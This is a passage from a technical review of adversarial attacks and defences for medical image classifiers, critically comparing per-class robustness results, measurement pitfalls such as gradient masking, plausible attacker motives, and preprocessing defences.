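| Robust (+0.24) | Compact | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Robust (+0.24) | Spread-out | 18.9% | 35.2% |

Robust training can make the gap in clean error between classes much wider without making the classifier much worse overall. In this case, the gap grows from 7 points to almost 18, while the overall clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1% and the overall error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%.

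The result doesn't depend on these particular values. The best classifier chooses the spread-out class when the sum of the d numbers plus a constant b is positive, with

b = (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) · dη − K · √( 4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + dσ²q ), where q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1).

Robust training replaces η by η − ε. Because b increases with η, this lowers b for any K above 1 and any ε below η, and the classifier assigns more cases to the compact class. If the classes have equal spread, the boundary stays in the middle and robust training affects both classes equally.

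The model's linear classifier can only move a boundary, so robust training increases the spread-out class's error under attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust error for cats fell from 100% to 82.7%. The model can explain why adversarial training helps some classes more than others, but not where the benefit comes from. It also assumes that harder classes are more spread out, and the error rates alone don't show that pictures of cats are more spread out than pictures of cars.

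Its ordinary boundary may be more relevant to medicine, because most medical networks that researchers have attacked had ordinary training. With this boundary, the attack changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one for about 21% of the compact class but only 13% of the spread-out class. The compact class has fewer cases on the wrong side of the boundary, but more within one unit of it. A diagnosis can therefore be both easier to recognise and easier to change, as Pagonis and colleagues found for meningioma.

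#### Is difficulty a fixed property of a class?

Two other works trace the differences to the classes themselves. Ahn, in an undated report on the website of Brown University's computer science department, attributes the disparities in CIFAR-100 mainly to how hard each class is to learn from clean images, and says adversarial training magnifies them. Shah and colleagues see the repeated weakness of cats across defended CIFAR-10 networks as a property of the data. Cars were the most robust class in 10 of their 17 networks. However, their robustness score is computed from the network's confidence on unattacked images, so a class recognised with little confidence gets a low score whether or not it is easy to attack.

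The order of the classes can also change. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 8/255 and found that deer, not cats, had the fewest correct answers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tests networks that detect changes between satellite images, found that the vulnerable classes varied with the dataset and the model. It also warns against calling a rare or poorly recognised class robust because attacks on it seldom succeed, as there may be few correct answers to attack.

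### Few training images

Rarity can't be a necessary cause, because classes in CIFAR-10 differ in stability even though they have equal numbers of training images. Rarity also doesn't always make a class unstable. When Kalita and Singh removed most of the bird and cat images from the training data, those classes lost far more recall than stability.

In medical data the rarest disease is sometimes also the most easily changed. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used a black-box attack that changes a single pixel per image, to any value. They made 100 attempts per class against a ResNet-50 trained on seven kinds of skin lesion:

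| Class | Images in the dataset | Recall | Attempts that changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus (a common mole) | 6,705 | 95% | 4% |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 56% | 16% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 61% | 41% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 74% | 32% |
| Actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) | 327 | 62% | 41% |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 75% | 10% |
| Dermatofibroma (a harmless nodule) | 115 | 35% | 80% |

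The classes at the two ends of the table fit the idea that diagnoses of rare classes are easier to change, but vascular lesions are nearly as rare as dermatofibromas and the attack changed only 10% of their diagnoses. Low recall predicts the changes somewhat better than rarity does. The rank correlation with the share of changed diagnoses is −0.77 for recall and −0.58 for the number of images. With only seven classes, neither correlation is firm evidence, and because the rarest class also has the lowest recall, the effects of rarity and low recall can't be separated in these data.

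The 80% for dermatofibroma also rests on very few patients. Tsai and colleagues set aside 20% of the images for testing, which leaves about 23 dermatofibromas for 100 attempts. That number drops to about eight if they attacked only images that the network had diagnosed correctly, which they may have done. The network misdiagnosed 44% of melanomas before any attack, but only 16% of the attempts on melanomas count as successful, so they can't have counted those initial errors as successes.

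#### From healthy to diseased or the reverse

Tsai and colleagues also counted how often the attack changed a diagnosis from normal to diseased, and the reverse. For skin lesions, "normal" means the three benign classes (moles, benign keratoses and dermatofibromas). The attack changed 83 diagnoses from normal to diseased and 61 from diseased to normal, so they conclude that changing a normal diagnosis to a diseased one is easier.

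Dermatofibroma accounts for most of that difference. Of the 83 changes in the benign classes, 60 were from dermatofibroma, 57 to basal cell carcinoma and 3 to actinic keratosis. The other two benign classes changed in 23 of 200 attempts (12%), slightly less often than the diseased classes, which changed in 61 of 400 (15%).

Normal images were again easier to change in a set of chest X-rays that can show several findings. The attack made the network classify 95 of 100 normal images (95%) as diseased and 156 of 400 diseased images (39%) as normal. Tsai and colleagues conclude that disease is easier to hide than to invent in this dataset, but more diseased images changed in total only because they attacked four times as many. They had also left all normal images out of this network's training data, which may be why it found disease in them so readily.

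The rates for one-pixel attacks on all five datasets are:

| Dataset | Normal to diseased | Diseased to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 28% | 15% |
| Chest X-rays, several findings | 95% | 39% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 64% | 0% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 21% | 4% for pneumonia, 1.5% for COVID-19 |
| Retinal scans | 62% | 3% for drusen, 0% for neovascularisation and macular oedema |

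The retinal scans are evidence that neither rarity nor difficulty is a general cause of easily changed diagnoses. Normal scans made up almost half of the dataset and the network recognised nearly all of them, yet altering one pixel was enough to change the diagnosis for 62%. These figures don't show that diseased scans were more consistent, because the attacks on diseased images in the last two rows aimed only at a normal diagnosis. A scan with drusen that was rediagnosed as macular oedema would not count as changed.

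In the pneumonia dataset, the network already tended to diagnose disease, recognising every pneumonia case but only 65% of the healthy patients. An attack that causes a false pneumonia diagnosis therefore pushes the network towards an error it already tends to make, so it may be useful to check which class the changed diagnoses move to.

### The attack's preferred diagnosis

Medi and colleagues measure this with the Class False Positive Score. For class c it is

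the number of images from other classes that the network labels c / the number of all misclassified images,

so the scores of all classes add up to 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments deer were the easiest to misclassify, but the most frequent wrong answer was "cat". Targeted attacks on one network at 2/255 also succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". They suspect that cats look so varied that the network's region for "cat" borders on nearly everything else, but they didn't test this. Similarly, *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) links unequal robustness both to the class an image comes from and to the class it moves to.

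For the 224 skin diagnoses that changed in Tsai and colleagues' study, the score is 42% for basal cell carcinoma, 30% for moles and zero for vascular lesions. Dermatofibromas again account for most of the basal cell carcinoma score. If every original class counts equally, moles are the most common new diagnosis, at 38% compared with 28% for basal cell carcinoma. Moles were also the class that the attack changed least.

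#### One fixed perturbation for every image

The effect is much stronger when the attacker computes one perturbation, called a universal perturbation, and adds it to every image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such perturbations on skin lesion images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. On the skin images, one perturbation changed 92.2% of an Inception V3 network's diagnoses. Its root-mean-square size was about 6.6 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, and a random perturbation of the same size changed only 14.1%.

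Most of the attacked skin images were classified as actinic keratoses or dermatofibromas. Both classes are rare, with 229 and 76 of the 7,000 training images, although Hirano and colleagues repeated images from rare classes during training to compensate. They call the classes to which most attacked images are assigned "dominant".

Images that already have the diagnosis a perturbation pushes others toward will look stable. Suppose the perturbation raises the score (logit) for dermatofibroma by 3 on every image and leaves the other scores alone. An image classified as a mole, with a lead of 2 over dermatofibroma, changes diagnosis. An image classified as dermatofibroma with a lead of only 0.5, which almost any other attack would change, now leads by 3.5. Its stability under this perturbation therefore doesn't show how close it was to the decision boundary. Both skin studies used seven-class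 collections of 10,015 images. Dermatofibroma was the most easily changed diagnosis under the one-pixel attack, but it was one of the two diagnoses that images most often changed to under the universal perturbation.

The overall flip rate depends on how common the dominant classes are in the test set. Only 4.5% of the skin test images show one of the two dominant diseases, so a perturbation that makes the classifier assign every image to these classes changes about 95% of diagnoses. Assigning every image to "mole" would change only about a third, because two thirds of the images are moles.

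Rarity doesn't explain which class becomes dominant. Hirano and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each retinal class, and a dominant class appeared all the same. It also depended on the network:

| Images | Network | Dominant diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | Actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma |
| Skin lesions | VGG16 | Benign keratosis |
| Retinal scans | Inception V3 | Neovascularisation |
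| Retinal scans | ResNet-50 | Macular oedema |
| Chest X-rays | VGG16 | Pneumonia |
| Chest X-rays | VGG19 | Normal |

Under these perturbations, most pneumonia patients would keep their diagnosis with VGG16 but lose it with VGG19, although the two networks have nearly the same design and almost identical overall flip rates (49.8% and 49.3%). The rate for Inception V3 was 81.7% because the perturbation changed its diagnoses in both directions. The VGG networks would seem more robust if judged by the overall rate alone.

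The dominant diagnosis can also change with how the attacker limits the perturbation. The figures above come from attacks that limited its overall size. When the limit applied to the change in each pixel, VGG16 classified most chest X-rays as normal instead of pneumonia. The dominant diagnosis therefore depends on the combination of network, data and perturbation, so a class that seems robust in one test may not be robust in another.

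#### Perturbations for one image, one class or all images

If the images of a class share a weakness, a perturbation computed on some of them should also work on the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, provide a test on medical images. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on a great many tissue images, which turns each new image into a list of features for a simpler classifier to use. Theirs distinguished nine types of tissue from the colon and rectum with an overall accuracy of 97.37%. They computed perturbations for one image, for one class and for all images, then tried each kind on the images used to compute it and on new ones:

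| Perturbation made for | Accuracy on the images used | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| All images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

A perturbation made for a single image barely reduces accuracy on other images. One made for a whole class reduces accuracy on new images of that class to 29.80%, so images of the same tissue share a weakness. The universal perturbation reduces accuracy on new images even further, to about the level of guessing among nine classes, so much of the weakness is common to all tissues, although Wang and colleagues describe the class perturbation's effect on other tissues as small. Comparing the class and universal perturbations isn't quite fair, because the universal one distorts the features while the class one attacks the diagnosis directly. The published figures also pool the nine tissues, so they don't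 show which ones share a weakness most strongly.

The universal perturbation was computed on one foundation model with a budget of 20 (presumably grey levels on the 0–255 scale). It also reduced another model's overall accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52%, so the weakness can't be peculiar to one network.

Smooth muscle was less affected than the other tissues in all the models tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its even texture, which fine noise may not disrupt as easily as the varied texture of a tumour. If they are right, a tissue's appearance is a further cause, separate from rarity or resemblance. Smooth muscle could also seem resistant merely because the perturbation made the models label other tissues as smooth muscle, as happened with the dominant classes on skin and retinal images. That seems less likely, since the models' wrong answers were spread over many classes and didn't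 consistently favour any one.

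## How the choice of perturbation changes the result

For one of Hirano and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, the dominant diagnosis changed with how the attacker limited the perturbation. A class's consistency figure therefore applies to one model, one kind of perturbation and one budget. It also depends on what the test measures: whether any allowed change can flip the diagnosis, how often a random change does, or whether a known image fault, such as motion blur, does.

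### Worst-case, probabilistic and artefact consistency

Write f(x) for the classifier's diagnosis of image x. For the images of one true class:

- Worst-case consistency is the share of images for which f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget ε.
- Probabilistic consistency is the probability that f(x + δ) = f(x) when δ comes at random from a stated distribution, averaged over the images.
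- Artefact consistency is the share of images for which f(a(x)) = f(x), where a is a named artefact at a stated severity.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-case and probabilistic robustness almost as this report does, but compares the perturbed diagnosis with the true class instead of the original diagnosis, f(x). Its definitions therefore measure robust accuracy.

Worst-case and probabilistic consistency can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose 100 patients have a mass. With the first classifier, each patient's diagnosis flips under one in a million of the allowed perturbations. With the second, 80 patients' diagnoses flip under none of them, but the other 20 flip under half.

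| Consistency for mass | Worst-case | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0% | 99.9999% |
| Classifier 2 | 80% | 90% |

The first classifier is better against random noise, and the second is better against an attacker.

Real networks often resemble the first one, because random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, an attack of one grey level moved the margin by 0.59, since every change pushed it in the same direction. If each value goes up or down at random, the margin typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015. This is consistent with Pagonis and colleagues' MRI study, where control perturbations that were random but as large as the adversarial ones flipped no diagnoses.

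Random testing can't rule out rare changes in diagnosis. If 1,000 random perturbations leave an image's diagnosis unchanged, the true flip probability could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 perturbations would produce no flips about 5% of the time.

Worst-case consistency can't be higher than probabilistic consistency if all the random perturbations lie within the same budget. This limit doesn't necessarily hold for artefacts, because they often exceed the budget. For example, making an image 10% brighter changes a pixel value of 200 by 20 grey levels, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8.

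The artefacts that matter depend on how the image was made. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) simulates different artefacts for different kinds of medical image, each at several severities. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) uses microscope images of tissue and averages accuracy over a set of artefacts. This average can hide one harmful artefact, just as an overall figure can hide one failing class.

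### Random changes to bowel tissue images

The PathMNIST study by Zhang and colleagues, published in July 2026, combines the probabilistic and artefact approaches. They applied six kinds of corruption to images of nine types of bowel tissue, using the protocol from *PRBench*, and tested two networks. There were 7,180 test images. These are some of the overall results:

| Change to the image | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
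|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |
| Brightness (+) | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Brightness (−) | 76.83% | 77.03% |

Read as robust accuracy, as their formula implies, the figures for ResNet-18 compare with a clean accuracy of 90.68%.

Motion blur is by far the most harmful change in the table. ResNet-18's five figures average 64.6%, although one of them is only 40.20%. ResNet-50 is more robust to defocus and increased brightness, but the other differences between the networks are too small to mean much with this number of images. Zhang and colleagues don't state how strong each corruption was, so we can't conclude that motion blur is generally worse than defocus.

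They also don't report results by tissue type. If the nine tissues were equally common, an overall accuracy of 40.20% could mean that the classifier got every image wrong for five of them and stayed at about 90% accuracy on the other four.

### A malaria classifier and gradient masking

The answers to these questions can differ widely for a single malaria classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested networks that could run on a phone attached to a microscope. They used 27,558 images of red blood cells, half of them with malaria parasites, and set aside 15% for testing.

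Their main network was Swin-Tiny, a transformer that divides an image into patches and compares nearby patches with one another. They quantised it from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, which reduced its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and barely changed its accuracy. They expected the rounding to make attacks harder as well. These are the overall results for the quantised network, with budgets on the 0–1 pixel scale:

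| Perturbation | Budget or severity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 98% |
| Defocus blur | highest of five levels | 98.2% |
| PGD computed on another network | 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) | 81.0% |
| FGSM | not stated, at most 0.1 | 68.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps | 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) | 0.0% |

The quantised network seemed much safer than the original 32-bit one under FGSM, where the original kept only 15.0%, but this advantage disappeared under PGD. Hasan and colleagues describe attacking only images that the original network had diagnosed correctly, so the attack figures are close to retention. They don't report infected and healthy cells separately, but an overall figure of zero means that both classes were at zero.

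They attribute this to gradient masking, in which the network is still vulnerable to perturbations but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find them. Rounding can have this effect. If a network rounds a value to the nearest 0.01, raising it from 0.537 to 0.538 still gives 0.54, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. FGSM's single step can then easily go in the wrong direction, while PGD's repeated steps give it more chances to find one that works.

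Rounding may not have caused the difference. The published procedure computes the gradients for both attacks on the original network, which has no rounding to hide them, so the FGSM result shows only that perturbations made for the original network worked poorly on the quantised copy. PGD usually pushes an image far past the decision boundary, so its perturbations may still work despite the small differences between the two networks. But a gap of 53 points under FGSM is still surprising for such similar networks.

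Whatever the cause, the 68% is an upper limit on the network's worst-case robustness. If the FGSM budget was 0.03 or more, PGD did far more damage with a perturbation no larger than FGSM's.

#### Signs that an attack was too weak

Worst-case robust accuracy can't rise when the perturbation budget grows, because the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed some perturbations that cause errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) found that the share of images for which the network's top-ranked disease was correct rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew from 0.5/255 to at least 4/255. They suspected that 25 steps of PGD were too few for the larger budget.

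Another warning sign is a transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could always use the transferred perturbation, so a full search should do at least as well. For the Luxembourg network trained on three datasets combined, the same measure was 4.78% under the white-box attack but fell to between 2.25% and 2.53% under perturbations transferred from other networks, so the white-box search had evidently missed some perturbations that work.

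### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

Gradient masking is most misleading when researchers test a defence. Suppose a hospital compresses every X-ray before classifying it, which partly erases adversarial perturbations. If the researchers compute their attack against the classifier alone and then compress the attacked images, they learn only whether compression stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

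In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for perturbations that survive the compression. Where rounding makes the gradient zero, the attacker can compute the gradient without the rounding. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Kalita and Singh's stability detector became much less reliable once the attacker also aimed for a stable wrong diagnosis.

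Without an adaptive attack, a comparison between a defended and an undefended network favours the defence. The attack suits the undefended network, so the consistency measured there may be close to the true worst case. The same attack may miss most of the perturbations that work against the defended network, so its measured consistency can rise even if its worst-case consistency hasn't changed.

Medical researchers have often skipped this test. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, published between 2018 and 2021. They counted only two that considered strong defences, and five that used weak defences or ones that other researchers had already broken.

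Measuring the worst-case consistency of the diagnosis for one disease requires an attack that maximises the loss for that disease alone. When an X-ray classifier gives 18 yes-or-no answers, an attack on their combined loss may use up its perturbation budget on the answers that are easiest to change. Pneumothorax could then look stable only because changing other answers raised the combined loss more.

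### Whether the image still shows the same disease

If a perturbation removes the signs of a disease, the classifier should change its diagnosis. This hardly matters for changes of one or two grey levels, but it does for attacks that redraw the image.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They encoded an X-ray, added noise, and had the program reconstruct the image while following the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a placeholder whose meaning the attack can adjust. The attack changed only the part that turns the prompt into numbers, leaving the image generator and the classifier fixed, until the classifier misdiagnosed the reconstructed X-ray. Among the successful images, they chose the one closest to the original.

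They tested the networks DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet on detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and on detecting 15 chest conditions at once. For atelectasis, the attack lowered DenseNet's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389, ResNet's from 0.756 to 0.565 and EfficientNet's from 0.678 to 0.403. An AUROC below 0.5 means images without atelectasis tended to get higher atelectasis scores than images with it.

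A clinician then assessed whether the altered X-rays still supported the same diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 4.1% of cases for atelectasis and 26.2% for the images with several possible diseases, so the lower figure doesn't represent the whole study. Pal and colleagues don't state how many images the clinician read. They call this an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

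The two figures lead to quite different conclusions about an attack. If F is the flip rate and u is the share of images whose true diagnosis has changed, then for at least F − u of the images, the classifier's diagnosis has changed but the clinician's has not. At a hypothetical flip rate of 60%, that is at least 55.9% of the atelectasis images but only 33.8% of the multi-disease ones.

Some of the clinician's changes may also be unrelated to the attack. Radiologists don't always agree, and a second reading of the same unaltered X-ray could differ from the first, but the study doesn't report such a comparison. It also doesn't report what happens when Stable Diffusion reconstructs an X-ray without trying to mislead the classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the reconstruction alone.

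Pal and colleagues found that their own attack did more damage than FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner. But the PGD attack they ran barely affected two of the three networks on the atelectasis task, lowering ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, and they don't report its perturbation budget. PGD has reduced other medical networks to zero accuracy, so their PGD result is a weak basis for comparison.

The defences helped only slightly. The following AUROC figures are for the multi-disease task, where EfficientNet scored 0.799 on unaltered images:

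| Defence | Under PGD | Under the diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Smoothing | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Training with 50% attacked images | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Training with 75% attacked images | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Smoothing and compression remove fine noise, but the diffusion attack relies on broader changes. The best defence raised the AUROC only a little above chance. This score combines all the diseases, so it doesn't show which diagnoses would have changed.

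### Several diseases in one X-ray and disputed labels

Even an unaltered chest X-ray may not have a single correct answer, because it can show several diseases and experts may disagree about which ones. CheXpert includes an "uncertain" label. An image that one doctor considers adversarial may also look like a legitimate case to another.

Disputed labels affect robust accuracy more than consistency. Robust accuracy uses the true label to decide which images belong to the class and to judge the diagnosis after the attack, while consistency uses it only for the first. Researchers can therefore check how much disputed labels affect consistency by reporting it with and without the uncertain images.

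Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy to allow for several diseases in one image. It is the share of the network's k highest-ranked diseases after the attack that are also among the k highest-ranked true labels. If two of three match, the image scores 67%.

They applied it to networks of the same design, DenseNet-121, trained on different collections of X-rays. The table shows overall results for images from the NIH collection under white-box PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255 (presumably one grey level):

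| Training data | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |

The network trained on NIH data is the most robust for k = 1, but three others are more robust for k = 3. The result also depends on the test images. For k = 1, the same network scored 34.4% on X-rays from CheXpert and 3.3% on those from PadChest.

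When an image shows only one disease, the measure's list of three true labels needs two more entries. All the remaining diseases are equally absent, and the definition doesn't say which ones to choose. Ghamizi and colleagues also don't report the measure on unaltered images, so part of each network's low score may not be due to the attack.

Another of their measures concerns which errors are plausible. In the NIH data, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis but rarely with pneumothorax. Their risk-based attack pushes the network towards diseases that rarely accompany its original top diagnosis. This attack lowered the NIH network's 1-robust accuracy from 13.8% to 2.7%. However, diseases that rarely occur together are not necessarily especially dangerous to confuse, so a hospital would still have to judge the harm itself.

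Under the risk-based attacks, the RSNA network had the lowest squared error of the six, making it the most robust by that measure, but none of its three top-ranked diseases matched the true list for any image. Its scores moved very little but weren't useful for diagnosis. None of these measures gives a separate result for each of the 18 diseases, so they can't show which disease accounts for a network's failures.

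### Who would attack a hospital?

Many of the lowest figures in this field come from white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model, and attackers rarely have that access to a hospital's system. Ghamizi and colleagues call access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic, yet only five of the 16 papers they reviewed tested an attacker with less access. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, noted that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research, and Hasan and colleagues still described the threat as theoretical in 2026.

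Samuel Finlayson, who led much of the early work on attacks in medicine, was more worried about people altering images for money than to harm patients. He said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" than altering a cancer diagnosis. Some doctors and hospitals already bill for more expensive procedures than they performed, and they have a reason to alter images if an insurer checks claims with a classifier.

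Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, concentrate on insurance fraud, where the person who sends the image may profit from the diagnosis and can alter the image without breaking into anything. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* adds that another possible motive is to get a favourable result in a clinical trial. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) suggests asking whether the people who supply the data and those who run the system want different things, and accepts that in many settings they don't.

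A financial motive makes some classes more relevant than others. A clinic that earns money from treating a disease would want healthy images to look diseased, so the insurer should check how consistently healthy images keep their diagnosis under attacks aimed at that disease. The class average may overstate this consistency, because the clinic could choose which images to alter. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, recounts Finlayson's point that experts would find it hard to prove manipulation in borderline cases. Those diagnoses may also be the easiest to change.

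Such a person might be able to compute a perturbation without the insurer's model. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, succeeded with both white-box and black-box attacks on classifiers in three areas of medicine. Transfer attacks need even less access, but their results vary widely. Perturbations transferred between the Luxembourg networks, which all had the same design, reduced accuracy to about the same level as white-box ones did. In the malaria study, Swin-Tiny kept 81% accuracy against perturbations from MobileNetV3, a small network of a different type, even at more than three times the budget that reduced its accuracy to zero in the white-box test.

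An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's design can compute a perturbation on several networks together. In Curl and colleagues' tests, this raised the average success rate of transfer attacks from about 81% to 92.3%. This is weak evidence about real diagnoses, because their networks weren't trained on medical data. Still, many medical systems use one of a few standard designs, so an attacker may well guess the right one.

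Worst-case testing can be useful even if nobody attacks the hospital. If a class has a proven worst-case consistency of 70%, no perturbation within the budget can change more than 30% of its diagnoses, whether it comes from an attacker, a faulty detector or a software error. A test with PGD can show that a classifier is fragile, but it can't prove such a limit. According to a summary by a US government patient-safety site, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that regulators assess resistance to such attacks when they review medical devices based on machine learning.

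A poor result under adversarial attack doesn't predict how many patients will get a different diagnosis in ordinary use. The malaria network scored 0% under PGD, but even the strongest blur had no visible effect on its accuracy. A clinic that takes its own images and gains nothing from a false diagnosis would probably find it more useful to know how consistent the diagnoses for each disease are under image artefacts. An insurer that receives images from the people it pays has more reason to look at the worst case.

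## Defences that leave the trained classifier unchanged

A hospital that buys a classifier often can't retrain it, but it can still process each image before classifying it, take a vote among the diagnoses for several altered copies of the image, or reject doubtful diagnoses. Any of these defences may make diagnoses more consistent for one disease but worse for another. Most studies that test them on medical classifiers report only overall accuracy, which can hide such differences.

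### Blurring and denoising

An adversarial perturbation usually varies a lot from one pixel to the next, while most anatomy changes gradually. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so it removes more of the perturbation than of the anatomy. However, some diseases show up only in fine detail, which blurring can also remove.

Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel up or down by 4 grey levels, with independent signs, and a blurring filter then averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. This reduces the typical change to 4/√9, or about 1.3 grey levels. A mass 20 pixels wide and 30 grey levels brighter than the lung keeps its full contrast except near the edge, so it stands out from the perturbation three times as clearly as before. An equally bright line one pixel wide, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, fills only three of the nine pixels, so its contrast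 drops from 30 to 10. The perturbation shrinks by the same factor, so the line stands out no better than before, and it is now much fainter than the lines in the training images. Blurring could therefore make the diagnosis of mass more stable and cause the classifier to miss pneumothorax even on unaltered X-rays.

A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its window. It would erase a line one pixel wide, because six of the nine values are background. An attacker who knows that the defence uses an averaging filter can change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so that most of the perturbation survives.

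*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) uses an autoencoder instead of a fixed filter. The autoencoder is a network that encodes each image and then reconstructs it, and the classifier receives the reconstruction. The paper tests this on chest X-rays of children aged one to five, classed as bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or normal. PGD reduced the overall accuracy of one classifier, VGG16, by up to 67%, and the autoencoder recovered up to 16%.

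The autoencoder's design may explain why it recovered so little. Ashraf and colleagues trained it only to reproduce clean images, so it was never trained to remove perturbations. Its narrowest layer also holds 100,352 numbers (56 × 56 × 32), twice as many as the 50,176 pixels of the X-ray, so it need not discard fine noise. Its final mean squared error on validation images was 0.0173. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.13, or 34 grey levels, which is larger than the perturbation at four of the five budgets they tested.

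Training on mean squared error can also favour some diseases over others. If the autoencoder erases a nodule of ten pixels that differs from its surroundings by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by only 0.1 / 50,176, or 0.000002. Erasing a pneumonia that clouds half a lung would raise the error far more.

### Voting over noisy copies

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) combines filtering with a vote. It makes 10,000 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy, filters and classifies them all, and returns the most frequent diagnosis. An adversarial perturbation has to point in a precise direction to work, and the random noise is meant to disrupt the perturbation in most of the copies. Diagnosing one chest X-ray this way takes 3.8 seconds.

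The method abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split in votes between the top two diagnoses, using a threshold of p = 0.001. When only two diagnoses get votes, a lead of about 330 votes out of 10,000 is enough to pass. Passing means that another 10,000 copies would probably give the same top diagnosis, but that diagnosis may still be wrong.

The tests used chest X-rays (COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal) and DermaMNIST, a version of the seven-class skin collection with images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The table gives overall accuracy for ResNet-18 under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The noise is salt-and-pepper, which turns random pixels black or white.

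| Defence | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, PGD | Skin, unaltered | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Median filter, no vote | 94.4% | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.0% |
| Vote, no filter | 65.4% | 21.2% | 68.5% | 8.3% |
| Vote with median filter | 91.2% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 64.1% |

Neither the filter nor the vote helps much alone, but together they seem to undo nearly all the damage. The paper describes no adaptive attack, so this result is less remarkable than it would be against an attacker who knew about the defence. Several of the paper's figures also suggest that the perturbations were poorly matched to the defended system. An attack aimed at the whole system should not improve its diagnoses, but with ResNet-50, the vote with a median filter scored 68.7% on unaltered skin images and 78.5% on images perturbed with seven steps of PGD. In a test with heavier noise,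 accuracy on X-rays rose from 50.0% without a perturbation to 73.0% at 16/255.

The skin results are also weak evidence about rare diseases. About 67% of the images in this collection show common moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would score about 67%, slightly more than the 64.1% the defended network scored under PGD. The network could have reached that score by identifying most of the melanomas or none of them. One of the retrained networks in the same paper scores between 66.7% and 66.9% in every column, with or without an attack, so it looks very much as if it always answers "mole".

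Something similar probably happened on the X-rays with AG-Sononet-16, a network designed for ultrasound. Without a filter, its vote had the same accuracy, 28.2%, on unaltered images and under every white-box attack, with all three kinds of noise. Random guesses would produce slightly different figures each time, although Xu and colleagues call this random guessing. If the network gave every noisy copy the same diagnosis, each of the three classes had a consistency of 100%, even though two of them had an accuracy of zero.

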